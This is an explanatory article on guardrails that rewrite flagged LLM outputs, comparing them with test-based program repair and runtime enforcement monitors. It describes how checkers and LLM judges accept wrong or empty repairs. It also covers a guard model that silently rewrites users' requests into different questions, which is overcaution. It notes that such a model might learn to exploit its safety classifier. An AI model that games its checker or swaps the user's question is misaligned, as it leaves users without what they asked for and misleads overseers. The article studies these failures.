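# Repairs that satisfy the checker but miss the intent

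## What it means to repair a flagged output

A guardrail is software that checks what a language model has written before the user sees it. When a check fails, most guardrails block the text, and either the user gets a refusal or the model starts again from scratch. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, call this the dominant approach in deployed systems and propose that the guardrail instead rewrite the failing text and check the new version. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, a guide for companies that build on Amazon's cloud, describes a similar loop in which the company's application sends a rejected reply back to a model with the policy rules it broke, then checks the new reply. Rewriting saves replies that blocking would throw away, but the user's only assurance about the new text is that it passed an automatic check.

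### Five rewrites of one reply

The following example is invented. A shop gives refunds within 30 days to customers who have a receipt, and it exchanges only unopened goods. A customer asks the shop's chatbot how long she has to return a kettle and whether she needs the receipt. After a greeting, the chatbot answers: "You can get a refund within 60 days, no receipt needed." Both halves are wrong. The shop's guardrail has a single rule about refunds, which flags any reply that states a refund period other than 30 days. The rule catches the 60, and a second model rewrites the reply. It might produce any of these:

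| Rewrite | Verdict of the rule | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| "You can get a refund within 30 days if you have the receipt." | Accepted | The shop's actual terms |
| The sentence deleted, the greeting left | Accepted | Nothing |
| "Refunds follow our policy." | Accepted | Nothing she can use |
| "You can get a refund within 30 days, no receipt needed." | Accepted | The right period and a false statement about the receipt |
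| "You can get a refund within 30 days if you have the receipt. You can exchange any item at any time." | Accepted | The right refund terms and a false promise about exchanges |

The rule accepts all five because none of them states a wrong period. Only the rewrite at the top of the table is correct.

The rule in this story is a *checker*, an automatic test that accepts or flags an output. A checker can also be a trained classifier, a program that verifies claims against a source, or a language model acting as judge. The second model is the *rewriter*, and the replacement it offers for the original output is a *repair*. The *intent* includes both the shop's goal for the check, which is that customers hear its true terms, and what the customer legitimately asked for. The rule captures very little of this intent because it measures only one number.

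A repair is *plausible* if the checker accepts it, whether or not it is right. It is *correct* if it removes the fault, does no new damage and still serves the request. A plausible repair that is not correct is an *overfitting* repair, and the table has four. "30 days, no receipt needed" is an *incomplete fix*, because part of the original fault remains. The promise about exchanges is a *regression*, because it damages something that was right before. The original reply misled the customer about refunds but gave her no false belief about exchanges. The deletion and the vague sentence contain nothing false, so neither label fits them well. They fail because the customer still does not know whether to look for her receipt.

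These verdicts came from reading each rewrite against the shop's terms and the customer's question, not from the checker. An *oracle* is whatever decides what the right result is, and here it is a person who has the refund policy. The shop could try to bring the rule closer to that person's judgment by requiring the words "30 days" and "receipt". The stricter rule would catch the deletion and the vague sentence. But it would still accept "30 days, no receipt needed", which contains both phrases, and it would now reject a good rewrite that spelled out "thirty days".

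### The same problem in program repair

Software engineers have studied this gap for more than a decade in tools that fix bugs automatically. *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018) defines a bug as a deviation between a program's expected behaviour and what actually happened. In most of this research, a test suite defines the expected behaviour. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects, a comparison called an assertion. A repair tool receives the buggy program and a suite in which at least one test fails. The failing test shows the bug, and the passing tests represent behaviour that the fix should preserve. The tool then searches for a *patch*, a change to the code that makes every test pass.

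*ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) divides repair into locating suspicious code, generating candidate patches and running the tests on each candidate. GenProg, an early tool described in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015), looks for code that runs during the failing tests, then deletes pieces of it or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program. It scores each variant by the tests it passes, then recombines and mutates a selection that favours high scores. It repeats this until a variant passes every test or time runs out. The tests are its only source of information about what the program is meant to do.

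A toy function from *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) shows the consequence. The function `add(x, y)` should return the sum of two integers, but it returns x − y whenever x is 10. Suppose the suite has two tests, `add(5, 5)`, which correctly gives 10, and `add(10, 8)`, which should give 18 but gives 2. The right patch returns x + y in every case. But a patch that exempts only the pair (10, 8) from the faulty branch also passes both tests, and it leaves `add(10, 3)` at 7. A patch that returns 10 + y whenever x is 10 or more passes too. It fixes every case in which x is 10 but breaks `add(12, 3)`, which used to give 15 and now gives 13.

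Yu and colleagues precisely define two ways a patch can fail, incomplete fixing and regression introduction. Let *B* be the set of inputs on which the program misbehaves and *C* the set on which it behaves correctly. A patch repairs some subset *R* of *B* and breaks some subset *X* of *C*. A perfect patch has *R* = *B* and *X* = ∅. Incomplete fixing means that *R* is a proper subset of *B*, regression introduction means that *X* is not empty, and one patch can do both.

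Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, call a patch plausible if the patched program passes all the tests and correct if it "fixes and only fixes the bug". Zhang and colleagues instead require a correct patch to be equivalent to the fix that the developer intended. The two definitions could differ in borderline cases, but under both, correctness depends on something outside the test suite. Smith and colleagues took the term "overfitting" from machine learning, where it describes a model that does well on its training data and badly on new data.

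Two cases from this work resemble the refund example. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) found acceptance tests that checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for a run without errors. They call such a test a weak proxy. The shop's rule is also a weak proxy, since it accepts the absence of a wrong number as evidence that the right terms are present. Xiong and colleagues reproduce the other case, a patch to a Java charting library where a drawing method crashed when a chart had no dataset. The repair tool jKali inserted a `return` at the top of the method, so it no longer drew anything. Both the failing test and a related passing test checked only that no exception occurred, so the patched method passed both. This patch removes the needed behavior along with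 the error, as deleting the refund sentence did, and Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches they examined amounted to similar deletions.

### How far the comparison carries over to text

In the comparison with program repair, the flagged reply corresponds to the buggy program, the checker to the test suite, the rewriter to the patch generator, and the intent to the requirement the software was meant to meet. In both settings, the search stops when a candidate passes the checker or the test suite.

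Researchers working on automatic text editing have drawn much the same distinction. In *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) wanted systems that rewrite false claims using evidence from Wikipedia. They required each correction to be intelligible, be supported by the evidence and address the error in the claim. Without the last requirement, a system could change "France is in South America" to "France is a republic", which the evidence supports, instead of "France is in Europe". "Refunds follow our policy" evades the error in the same way. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) describe a cruder evasion in *RARR*. If an editing system's score depends only on whether sources support the text, the system can get a perfect score by replacing the passage with any document it has retrieved. They therefore also score how much of the original the revision preserves.

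The comparison is weakest on passing tests. A repair tool normally has some, and they protect at least part of what already works, but the shop's rule has no equivalent. Some text pipelines include a partial substitute. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a pipeline that repaired answers a model had written from retrieved documents. Before accepting an edit, the pipeline looked for numbers, dates and names that the source lacked, and verified the edited text again. These checks guard against new inventions but not against lost meaning. In one case, the pipeline replaced a flagged claim about a classy and casual ambiance with a sentence from the source about a menu that was "too scattered and overwhelming". The edit passed, though Mulakkayala and colleagues count it as a failure.

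### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer who doubts a patch can run the program on a thousand new inputs, but a reply is a fixed string, and any check on it is some kind of reading. The sets *B* and *C* also have no exact counterpart in text. The closest equivalent is to divide the reply into false claims and true ones, but a single claim can be partly true. One claim in the data of Mulakkayala and colleagues reads "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supports the prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removes something true along with the invented date, while rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" keeps the supported half.

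AWS's product gets closer to execution than most because it translates a reply into logic. For a question about parental leave, it might derive the premises that the employee works full-time and has been there for 24 months, and the claim that she is eligible. It then tests whether the company's policy rules prove the claim. In its documentation, AWS calls a reply that passes "mathematically proven correct" given those premises and rules, but warns that the verdict covers only the claims the system translated. If the refund shop had written rules about periods and receipts but not exchanges, the false promise about exchanges would probably not be translated, and the refund terms beside it could still be marked valid.

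A second difficulty is that text seldom has one reference answer. Program repair benchmarks usually include the developer's own fix for comparison, but a correct patch can differ from it. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed syntactically from the developer's version. A correct refund reply can also be worded in many ways. Reference edits are scarce too, and Gao and colleagues note that they often exist only for specialised domains. To cover a wider range of tasks, their evaluation uses no reference edits and instead compares the revision with both the evidence and the original passage. To compare it with the original, they multiply a human verdict on whether the revision keeps the original's intent, 1 or 0, by a measure of how few characters changed. The human verdict is necessary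 because "30 days, no receipt needed" differs from the flagged reply by a single character, so it would score better than the correct rewrite on edit distance alone.

Wu and colleagues list four oracles available in program repair: an existing assertion, a newly written requirement test, a reference implementation and a human reviewer. The policy document is enough to check what the refund reply says about the period and the receipt, but a reader has to judge whether "Refunds follow our policy" answers the customer's question.

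Patches and rewrites also have different lifetimes. Monperrus separates behavioural repair, which changes a program's code, from state repair, which changes the state of one execution while it is running. Rewriting a reply is closer to state repair because it leaves the model unchanged, and the model that wrote "60 days" may write it again for the next customer. A bad patch does harm every time the code runs, but developers can review it before release and later tests may expose it. A bad rewrite harms one conversation, but it usually reaches the customer within seconds, too soon for anyone to review it. Complaints are also a poor way of finding bad rewrites, because if the customer happens to have kept her receipt, the half-corrected reply does her no harm and she has no reason to write in.

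Many checkers are statistical. An assertion compares a result with a fixed expected value, whereas RAIL Guard's checker combines classifiers with simple heuristics in its fast mode and uses a language model as judge in its thorough mode. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared human annotations with the output of one statistical checker, a language model that scores how well each claim is supported. At the threshold they used, the checker flagged 2,584 of the claims they could compare. The annotators had marked a fault in only 1,035 of these, a precision of 0.401, and the checker missed another 171 claims that they had marked. When language models judged whole answers, one found unsupported content in 65.2% of a set of rewritten answers and another found it in 97.7% of the same set.

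A failing test usually points to a real bug, but a sentence that a statistical checker flags may be fine, and then the correct repair is to leave it alone. Acceptance by a statistical checker is also weaker evidence than a passing test. A plausible patch does at least pass its tests, if the test harness works. A rewrite can overfit because the check measures too little, as with the shop's rule, but also because a check that measures the right thing returns the wrong verdict. A claim verifier given the full refund policy could still accept "60 days".

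## How a guardrail rewrites an output and what its check guarantees

Guardrails that repair mostly run some version of this loop:

```
candidate = the model's draft
attempts = 0
repeat:
    verdict, findings = check(candidate)
    if verdict is "accept":
        release candidate and stop
    if attempts = limit:
        carry out the fallback and stop
    fault = locate(candidate, findings)
    candidate = rewrite(candidate, fault, findings, request, policy)
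    attempts = attempts + 1
```

The developer of the application usually decides what the rewriter receives, how many attempts the loop allows and what the fallback is. These choices affect how good the repairs are and what the user can conclude when a reply gets through.

### What the rewriter receives

The feedback can be little more than a list of forbidden words. In Guardrails AI's software library, each check, called a validator, has an action for outputs that fail. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* illustrates one such action, "reask", with the output "damn you!". The library sends the model an error message saying that the text contains toxic language and listing two banned words, only one of which occurs in the text. The message shows which words to avoid but not what a suitable reply would be.

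AWS recommends a much fuller prompt that contains the rejected reply, the premises and claims that the checker translated into logic, the policy rules that the claims contradict, and an instruction to answer the user's question accurately. AWS also advises developers to supply the full policy or the source documents. When a reply is correct under some conditions but not all, the checker's finding includes a scenario in which the reply would be false. If the shop's chatbot had written only "You can get a refund within 30 days", the scenario might be a customer without a receipt, and the rewriter would receive the missing condition.

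Other systems give the rewriter the checker's reasons. Verma and colleagues provide the dimensions on which the text failed and an explanation for each. In *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), a language model plans how to look for unsupported content, carries out the plan step by step, and then answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the rewriter works from that written analysis. An analysis that flags the wrong sentence therefore directs the rewriter to the wrong place.

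A system can also locate the fault by experiment. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) present in *Safety Reconstructed*, classifies a text by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain its words. To find which words led to an unsafe verdict, it hides each word in turn and measures how the unsafe score changes. It then masks the riskiest words and fills the gaps with words that fit the label "safe". The rewriting step is given a precise location and a target label, but no explanation of what was wrong.

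### When the loop stops

AWS's checks only return findings, and the application decides whether to block a reply or handle it another way. AWS suggests a hard limit on rewriting iterations, typically two to five. In Guardrails AI's library, the developer sets the number of reasks, and Lek and colleagues set a budget for how much of the text the system may mask. A higher limit lets the system repair more replies, but it also makes a faulty checker more likely to accept a bad one.

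The fallback matters at least as much as the limit on attempts. When attempts run out, AWS allows either a default message or the best reply so far with a warning attached. Returning the best reply shows the user text that failed the check, which a default message approved in advance avoids.

*Ask Before You Answer* (2026) and *ContextGuard* (2026) both describe models that revise their own answers but fall back to the original draft if the revision looks damaged. This is sensible when the draft is merely imperfect, but a guardrail that did the same would release the text its checker had flagged.

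A reply can also get through without being validated. AWS returns a separate result for text that it cannot express in the policy's terms, and it advises developers to serve such a reply unvalidated or rely on other guardrail components. A vague rewrite such as "Refunds follow our policy" could well produce that result. AWS also warns that on two of its interfaces, the check does not run if a developer forgets to tag the text, and the developer still gets a normal response with no error.

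### What each form of rewriting can destroy

Rewriters change text in several ways, and the damage they can do depends on how much of it they touch.

| Form of rewriting | What it changes | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Marked words | Details that the user needs or asked for |
| Deletion | A word, sentence or data field | True content next to the fault, and the answer itself |
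| Replacing a span | A few words | Agreement with the rest of the text |
| Substituting source text | A claim | Dates and conditions, or relevance to the question |
| Regenerating with feedback | The whole reply | Anything that was right in the draft |
| Rewriting the request | The user's question | What the user wanted to know |

Redaction is easy to predict. In Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a validator for personal data replaces the name in "my name is John Doe" with a placeholder. This is probably what everyone wants in a published log, but it removes the answer when a user has asked for a colleague's address.

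A guardrail that deletes part of an output can leave a useless fragment. For example, Guardrails AI's "fix" action turns "damn you!" into "you!", which contains no banned word. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* mentions a validator that deletes any sentence it estimates to be hallucinated, so the user loses a true sentence whenever that estimate is wrong. The company recommends fixes and reasks only for simple uses. For complex ones, it advises developers to raise an error and handle it in their own code.

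Replacing a span can leave the rest of the text inconsistent with it. If a rewriter corrects a price but not the total that depends on it, the reply contradicts itself. *Ask Before You Answer* therefore instructs its rewriter to carry changed numbers through the rest of the answer.

Even a correction based on source text can leave out information the user needs. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers a correction feature, still in preview, that aligns unsupported claims with documents the developer supplies. In one example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a user asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." Microsoft gives the expected correction as "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number now matches the source, but the correction omits the date, which was the user's only clue that the rate might be out of date.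 Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources current, which would help here.

Regeneration can spoil the whole reply. Another example in Guardrails AI's documentation starts with a request to make up a fake person and an email address. The personal-data validator rejects the model's answer, and after one reask the model offers a "fictional person" whose name and email are both placeholders. The library labels this "validated output". The original answer probably needed no repair, because the request involved no real person's data. The accepted answer contains nothing the user asked for.

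Zhao and Zhang's results suggest that such cases are common in some tasks. They measured how much revision reduced the hallucinations that GPT-4o-mini detected, and how many revisions came close in meaning to a reference answer. With GPT-3.5 as the rewriter, revision cut detected hallucinations in question answering by 72.5%, but only 25.5% of revisions came close to the reference. In dialogue the figures were 89.0% and 83.0%. Some of the question-answering revisions may have been right but worded differently from the reference, so the gap may overstate the problem.

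#### Rewriting the request

A guardrail can also rewrite the user's prompt before the model answers. Lek and colleagues' system turned "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" into "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe." A user writing a disaster novel would get an answer to a different question. In their evaluation, the system kept masking and refilling words until another guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged the prompt safe or the budget ran out. On average, this converted 60.7% of prompts into ones Qwen3Guard accepted, but that figure does not measure whether the new prompts were useful to the user.

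Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, try to protect the user's purpose during training. Their guard model sorts requests into four levels of harm, refuses those at the top and rewrites borderline ones. Its training reward includes a safety score from a classifier called WildGuard and a usefulness score. For requests on the harmless side, the usefulness score measures how well the answer to the rewritten request serves the original one. For borderline harmful requests the formula is

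0.5 · R(x, y′) + 0.5 · R(x′, y′)

where x is the original request, x′ the rewritten one, y′ the answer to x′, and R a model's rating of how well an answer fits a request. Half of the reward thus depends on answering the new question well, whatever has become of the old one. Some such allowance is unavoidable, because a good answer to a harmful request is what the guardrail has to prevent.

The largest version of the guard model had an over-refusal rate of 0.0% across six benchmarks. However, Shen and colleagues count an over-refusal only when the model labels a harmless request completely harmful, so a harmless request that the model rewrites into a different question does not count. WildGuard also classified rewritten requests as safe or unsafe on these benchmarks, so the test was unlikely to expose any weakness of WildGuard that the model had learned to exploit. Shen and colleagues separately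 had GPT-4o rate the quality of 200 borderline rewrites.

Rewriters not used for safety can follow a stricter rule. *POaaS* (2026) describes a service that cleans up prompts for small language models. The service rejects paraphrases that change the meaning or drop a constraint, and if every candidate fails, it returns the original prompt. A safety rewriter cannot always preserve the user's meaning, because it may have to remove part of it.

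The main alternative to these repairs is to train the model to answer safely, for example with human feedback on its answers. A draft that already says "30 days with a receipt" needs no rewriting. Shen and colleagues object that such training takes a lot of data and computation, tends to lower performance on other tasks and can disrupt safeguards that already work. They present guard models as a complement to it. Training makes bad drafts rarer but does not check each reply before a customer reads it.

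### Soundness and transparency

The repair loop has an older counterpart in computer security called *runtime enforcement*, in which a monitor stands between a program and the outside world and intervenes when the program's actions would break a policy. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study a monitor called an *edit automaton*, a state machine that reads the program's actions one at a time and can suppress an action or insert others. Simpler monitors can only halt the program, much as a blocking guardrail stops a reply.

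Let σ be the sequence of actions that the program attempts, τ the sequence that the monitor lets out, and P the policy. The monitor *effectively enforces* P if two conditions hold for every σ:

- **Soundness:** τ satisfies P.
- **Transparency:** if σ satisfies P, then τ is equivalent to σ.

For a guardrail, σ is the draft and τ is the text that reaches the user. The designer defines what counts as equivalent, and the strictest definition requires the two sequences to be identical.

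Suppose the shop's guardrail replaces every draft that violates the policy with "Please ask a member of staff." It releases valid drafts unchanged, so soundness and transparency both hold for them. For invalid drafts, soundness holds because the replacement contains no false terms, and transparency does not apply. The guardrail therefore fully meets the definition, just as one that always wrote the correct refund terms would.

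Taleb, Hallé and Khoury illustrate the same gap with files in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*. The policy requires a program to eventually close every file it opens, but a program that opens several files leaves the last one open. The monitor could close that file. Because the definition allows it to replace an invalid sequence with any valid one, it could also delete every completed open-and-close pair or insert events unrelated to the program.

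#### When the checker can be wrong

Soundness and transparency are defined by the policy, but a guardrail can act only on its checker's verdict. Let C be the set of texts that the checker accepts and P the set that satisfies the policy. If the fallback is safe, the loop guarantees that any repaired text it releases is in C. Soundness requires every text in C to be in P, so a false acceptance violates it. Transparency requires every text in P to be in C, so a false alarm violates it by sending a good reply to the rewriter. Most of the flagged claims in Mulakkayala and colleagues' data were false alarms, and a repair loop could have needlessly changed any of them.

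A perfect checker would block every output that violates the policy and no others. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, if the model can produce any finite string, such a checker exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. A fixed list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on false statements of arithmetic does not, and any checker that blocked all such statements would also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not show how often checkers miss violations or block permitted outputs in practice. Amer and colleagues also stress that even perfect enforcement would not show that the policy was the right one.

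In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers agents that send emails and move money. A gate may allow an action, block it or replace it with another. If the gate relies on a fallible judge, it can guarantee at most a bound on the rate of missed violations, and a gate that blocks everything can meet any such bound. Ray therefore also tracks utility loss, the probability that the gate alters an action that complied with the policy. This penalises needless blocking but does not measure the quality of the substitute for a violating action, so the fixed sentence would again score as well as a correct repair.

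#### Time to hold text back

An edit automaton can withhold an action until later actions arrive. Ray's example is a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The automaton can hold each payment until its confirmation arrives, whereas a gate that must allow or block each payment immediately cannot enforce the policy without blocking legitimate payments.

Chatbots that display a reply while still writing it face a similar limit, because a rewriter cannot take back a sentence the customer has already read. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) covers guardrails for this setting, which must decide on each piece of text before it leaves the system. Guardrails AI's library can log a failure or raise an error while text is streaming, but its documentation lists every action that alters the output as unavailable.

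### Two monitors for one apple market

Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, came across the gap when they tried to verify a published example as an exercise. In the example, from Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, customers at a market can take apples, pay for them or browse. A customer who takes n apples must pay for n, either before or after taking them, but if a customer takes apples and does not pay immediately, the monitor must issue a warning and abort the transaction.

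The example came with an edit automaton drawn by hand. The same publication contained a theorem whose proof gives a recipe for constructing an automaton from a policy. Bielova and Massacci followed the recipe for the apple market and compared the two:

| Actions attempted | Output of the hand-drawn automaton | Output of the constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|
| pay(1); take(1) | take(1); pay(1) | pay(1); take(1) |
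| take(1); pay(2); take(2) | warn | Nothing |
| take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; take(2); pay(2) | Nothing |
| pay(1); browse; pay(2); take(2); browse | browse; warn | Nothing |

The sequence `pay(1); take(1)` is legal, and both automata allow it, because the policy treats the two orders as equivalent. The other sequences are illegal, and the two automata produce different outputs for them.

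Suppose a customer takes an apple without paying, browses, and then properly buys two. The hand-drawn automaton warns her about the unpaid apple and allows the purchase. The constructed automaton holds back every action until the whole sequence becomes legal. Nothing she does later can make taking the unpaid apple legal, so her purchase never goes through. Both automata are meant to enforce the same policy, and soundness and transparency give no reason to prefer either. Similarly, if a chatbot's reply has one false sentence and three useful ones, a guardrail could deliver the useful sentences or nothing.

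Neither automaton did what Bielova and Massacci expected from the English description. For this customer, they expected a warning, then the browsing, then the purchase, but the hand-drawn automaton dropped the harmless browsing. They wrote out 15 sequences and found three for which the description did not determine the correct output. When a customer pays for one apple, browses and then pays for two more, it is unclear whether the monitor should discard the earlier payment or keep waiting for her to take that apple. A better checker would not help here, because the people who wrote the policy had not decided what they wanted.

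Some policies do determine the replacement. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) considers systems in which a solver, a program that computes a verified answer, does the reasoning and a language model reports the result. If the report contradicts the solver, an enforcer replaces the model's conclusion with the value computed from the solver's verdict. Detecting the error requires the correct value, so a system that can reliably detect the error can also repair it. Software could likewise look up the shop's refund period, but the rest of what the customer needs to hear depends on her question.

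### Minimal change as a remedy

If soundness and transparency allow too much, designers can restrict what a monitor may do to bad input. Among the proposals Taleb and colleagues review, some let the monitor only delay actions or cut the sequence short, while others rank the possible corrections or give each intervention a penalty. Taleb and colleagues' own system generates every modification it is allowed to make, discards those that violate the policy and picks the highest-scoring one that remains. Somebody has to write the scoring rules, which are a further statement of intent.

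For text, the simplest score is the size of the edit. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which deals with systems that react to their surroundings in real time, describes transparency as making the minimal necessary intervention. A guardrail following this rule would choose, among all texts y′ that the checker accepts, the one with the smallest distance d(y, y′) from the draft y.

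Under the shop's rule, if distance is the number of changed characters, this method picks "30 days, no receipt needed". That fix is incomplete, but it changes only one character of the draft. No smaller edit could pass, because the unchanged draft fails.

A small edit can also make a true reply false. Suppose the shop adds a rule against curt refusals, and the rule flags "We do not give refunds without a receipt." Deleting "not" removes the refusal but reverses the policy. "Please bring your receipt, because we need it to give you a refund" keeps the policy but changes nearly every word, so any measure that counts changed words or characters will favour the false version.

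#### Rules that protect the draft

Several recent systems use more specific protections than edit size. *ContextGuard* gives the rewriter a list of passages to fix and a list of verified passages to leave alone. This protection depends on how accurate the verification is. If the auditor had wrongly verified "no receipt needed", the second list would protect the error.

*Ask Before You Answer* uses fixed rules to compare the revision with the draft. Unless the task calls for a change of length, the revision must keep at least half of the draft's length and 30% of its numbers. It must not introduce a year from outside the conversation, and it must still meet every word limit and similar constraint that the draft met. These rules would catch a rewriter that deleted most of an answer, but not one that deleted only the word "not". Taken literally, they would also reject the correct refund reply,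 because it drops the draft's only number, which was wrong. In a longer answer with many figures, correcting one number would not cause a rejection.

The agent in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) fixes accessibility faults in web pages by changing their styling. It accepts a change only if the total number of violations falls and no new type of violation appears. Otherwise it restores the page and tries again, up to three times. In a trial with a generator that produced only harmful changes, this loop rejected all 126 of them and left every page unchanged. This is good evidence that the loop works as designed, though only for faults that the automatic audit can detect. The rule also permits some regressions, such as a change that removes three violations of one type but introduces two new ones of the same type.

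#### What small edits are good for

A guardrail can use a model instead of a word count to check whether an edit preserves meaning, but reliability varies by model. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested four such judges on 80 passages, each altered by changing a short expression that affected the strength of a claim, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "often" to "always". The judges should have rejected every altered passage. Counting only usable verdicts, Gemma approved 34 of 76, DeepSeek 12 of 73, Qwen 1 of 78 and GLM none of 74.

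Kaliutau then had a model reword the rest of each passage while keeping the altered sentence word for word. Approvals rose to 61 of 77 for Gemma, 60 of 77 for DeepSeek, 27 of 78 for Qwen and 18 of 78 for GLM. A review of 24 of these rewrites found possible further changes in meaning in 20, which should have given the judges more reason to reject them.

These results support small edits because a reviewer is more likely to notice when one is wrong. This differs from the reason behind minimal change, since a small edit is no more likely to be right, as the refund reply shows. In one case, the original passage claimed that people often mistake familiarity for understanding, and DeepSeek rejected a version that changed "often" to "always". It then approved a reworded passage containing the same altered sentence, although its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

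## What program repair found about patches that pass their tests

Since 2015, researchers have measured how often patches that pass their tests are still wrong, mostly by running the patched programs on tests that weren't given to the repair tool. The early figures come from tools that mostly deleted and copied code, and language models repair programs quite differently. The reasons those patches failed are more relevant today than the figures.

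### Patches that delete the feature

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that the tool had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs, for $8 each. Later papers reported similar successes for two related tools, AE and RSRepair. Qi and colleagues then checked whether each patch behind these reports actually passed its tests and whether it removed the defect.

| Tool | Defects in the benchmark | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
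|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

Most of the reported patches gave wrong output on the tests they had supposedly passed. The fault was in the scripts that ran the tests. The scripts for the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff checked only exit codes, and the PHP script accepted even a patch that reduced the main function to `main(){ exit(0); }`. Wu and colleagues add that the PHP setup used the patched interpreter to help check its own test results.

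Most of the patches that did pass were also wrong. Qi and colleagues wrote new tests that exposed a defect in every plausible patch they called incorrect, so these verdicts do not depend on a reviewer's opinion. Fourteen of GenProg's 18 plausible patches amounted to removing a single piece of functionality, as did 22 of AE's 27 and 8 of RSRepair's 10.

Deletion passes so often because the failing test is commonly the only one that uses the faulty feature. Removing the feature removes the failure and breaks no other test. One such patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress non-zero files, and others opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues suggest that a weak test suite may be good enough for human developers but not, by itself, for an automatic tool. A developer knows what gzip is for and would not consider removing decompression.

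If most of these patches only delete code, a tool that can only delete code should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, Kali. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, which equals AE's result and slightly beats GenProg's. Kali did this without being given the name of the source file that contained the bug. Deleting code is occasionally the right fix, and both of GenProg's correct patches only removed code.

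Better tests ruled out GenProg's bad patches but did not help it find good ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added their new tests and ran GenProg again on the 103 defects it had not correctly fixed. It found patches for two of them, and when they added two more tests, it found none. Probably none of the edits GenProg can make would correctly fix these defects. A guardrail with a strict checker and a weak rewriter would similarly use its fallback more often. If the fallback is safe, that is still better than releasing a bad repair.

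### One test suite to guide the repair and another to judge it

Smith and colleagues, also in 2015, ran a controlled experiment on 998 buggy versions of six small programs, all written as homework by students in an introductory C course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. Most of the other came from running KLEE, a tool that analyses a program and generates tests to exercise every branch of it, on the instructor's solution.

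GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (also called RSRepair) tried to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The instructor's tests guided the repair, and the generated tests stayed hidden until a patch was final. GenProg found a plausible patch for 59.9% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. Each tool's median patch passed only 75% of the hidden tests.

Both the number and the origin of the guiding tests affected these results. Smith and colleagues gave the tools a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructor's tests, and patches guided by more tests did better on the hidden suite. The trend was statistically clear but not strong. When the researchers swapped the two suites, using the generated tests to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it, the patches did much worse.

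#### A patch that breaks more than it fixes

For example, one student's function for finding the median of three numbers failed one of the six generated tests and one of the instructor's seven. GenProg used the generated tests to produce a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one generated test, `med(2, 0, 1)`, has such an input, and the third number is the correct answer there, so the patch passed all six. But the patch gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, and it failed two of the instructor's tests, one more than the student's version.

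With a different random seed, GenProg also found a good patch for the same function. That patch returns the third number only after ruling out the other two. Both patches passed all six generated tests, so the tests did not distinguish the good patch from the other one.

When the original program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were about as likely to break hidden tests as to fix them. The average effect of TrpAutoRepair's patches was worse for better original programs. GenProg showed a slight trend in the other direction, but its average gain stayed close to zero even for the best programs. A crude change can improve a program that fails on many inputs, but a program that fails on only one has little left to fix and a lot of working behavior that the change could break.

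#### Students, small patches and voting

The students overfitted too. Each time they submitted their homework, they learned how many of the instructor's tests it passed but not what the tests were. Their final versions often failed the hidden tests, and the difference between their results and the tools' was not statistically significant. The students were beginners, so the comparison does not extend to professional developers, but it shows that overfitting is not unique to blind search.

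Smith and colleagues also tried two simple remedies. GenProg normally trims each patch to the edits it needs to pass the tests, on the theory that a small patch has less room for special cases. Turning this off made no detectable difference, which agrees with the refund example, where the smallest edit was an incomplete fix. The other remedy was to run several patches of the same program together and return the most common output. This barely helped, because the patches were so alike that they tended to share mistakes.

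### The odds against a correct patch

Many patches can pass the same tests, and a tool's chance of finding a correct one depends on how many of them are correct. Long and Rinard's 2016 work, as summarised by Wu and colleagues, examined the candidate patches available to SPR and Prophet, two tools that can make a wider range of edits than GenProg. Candidates that passed the tests but were wrong outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

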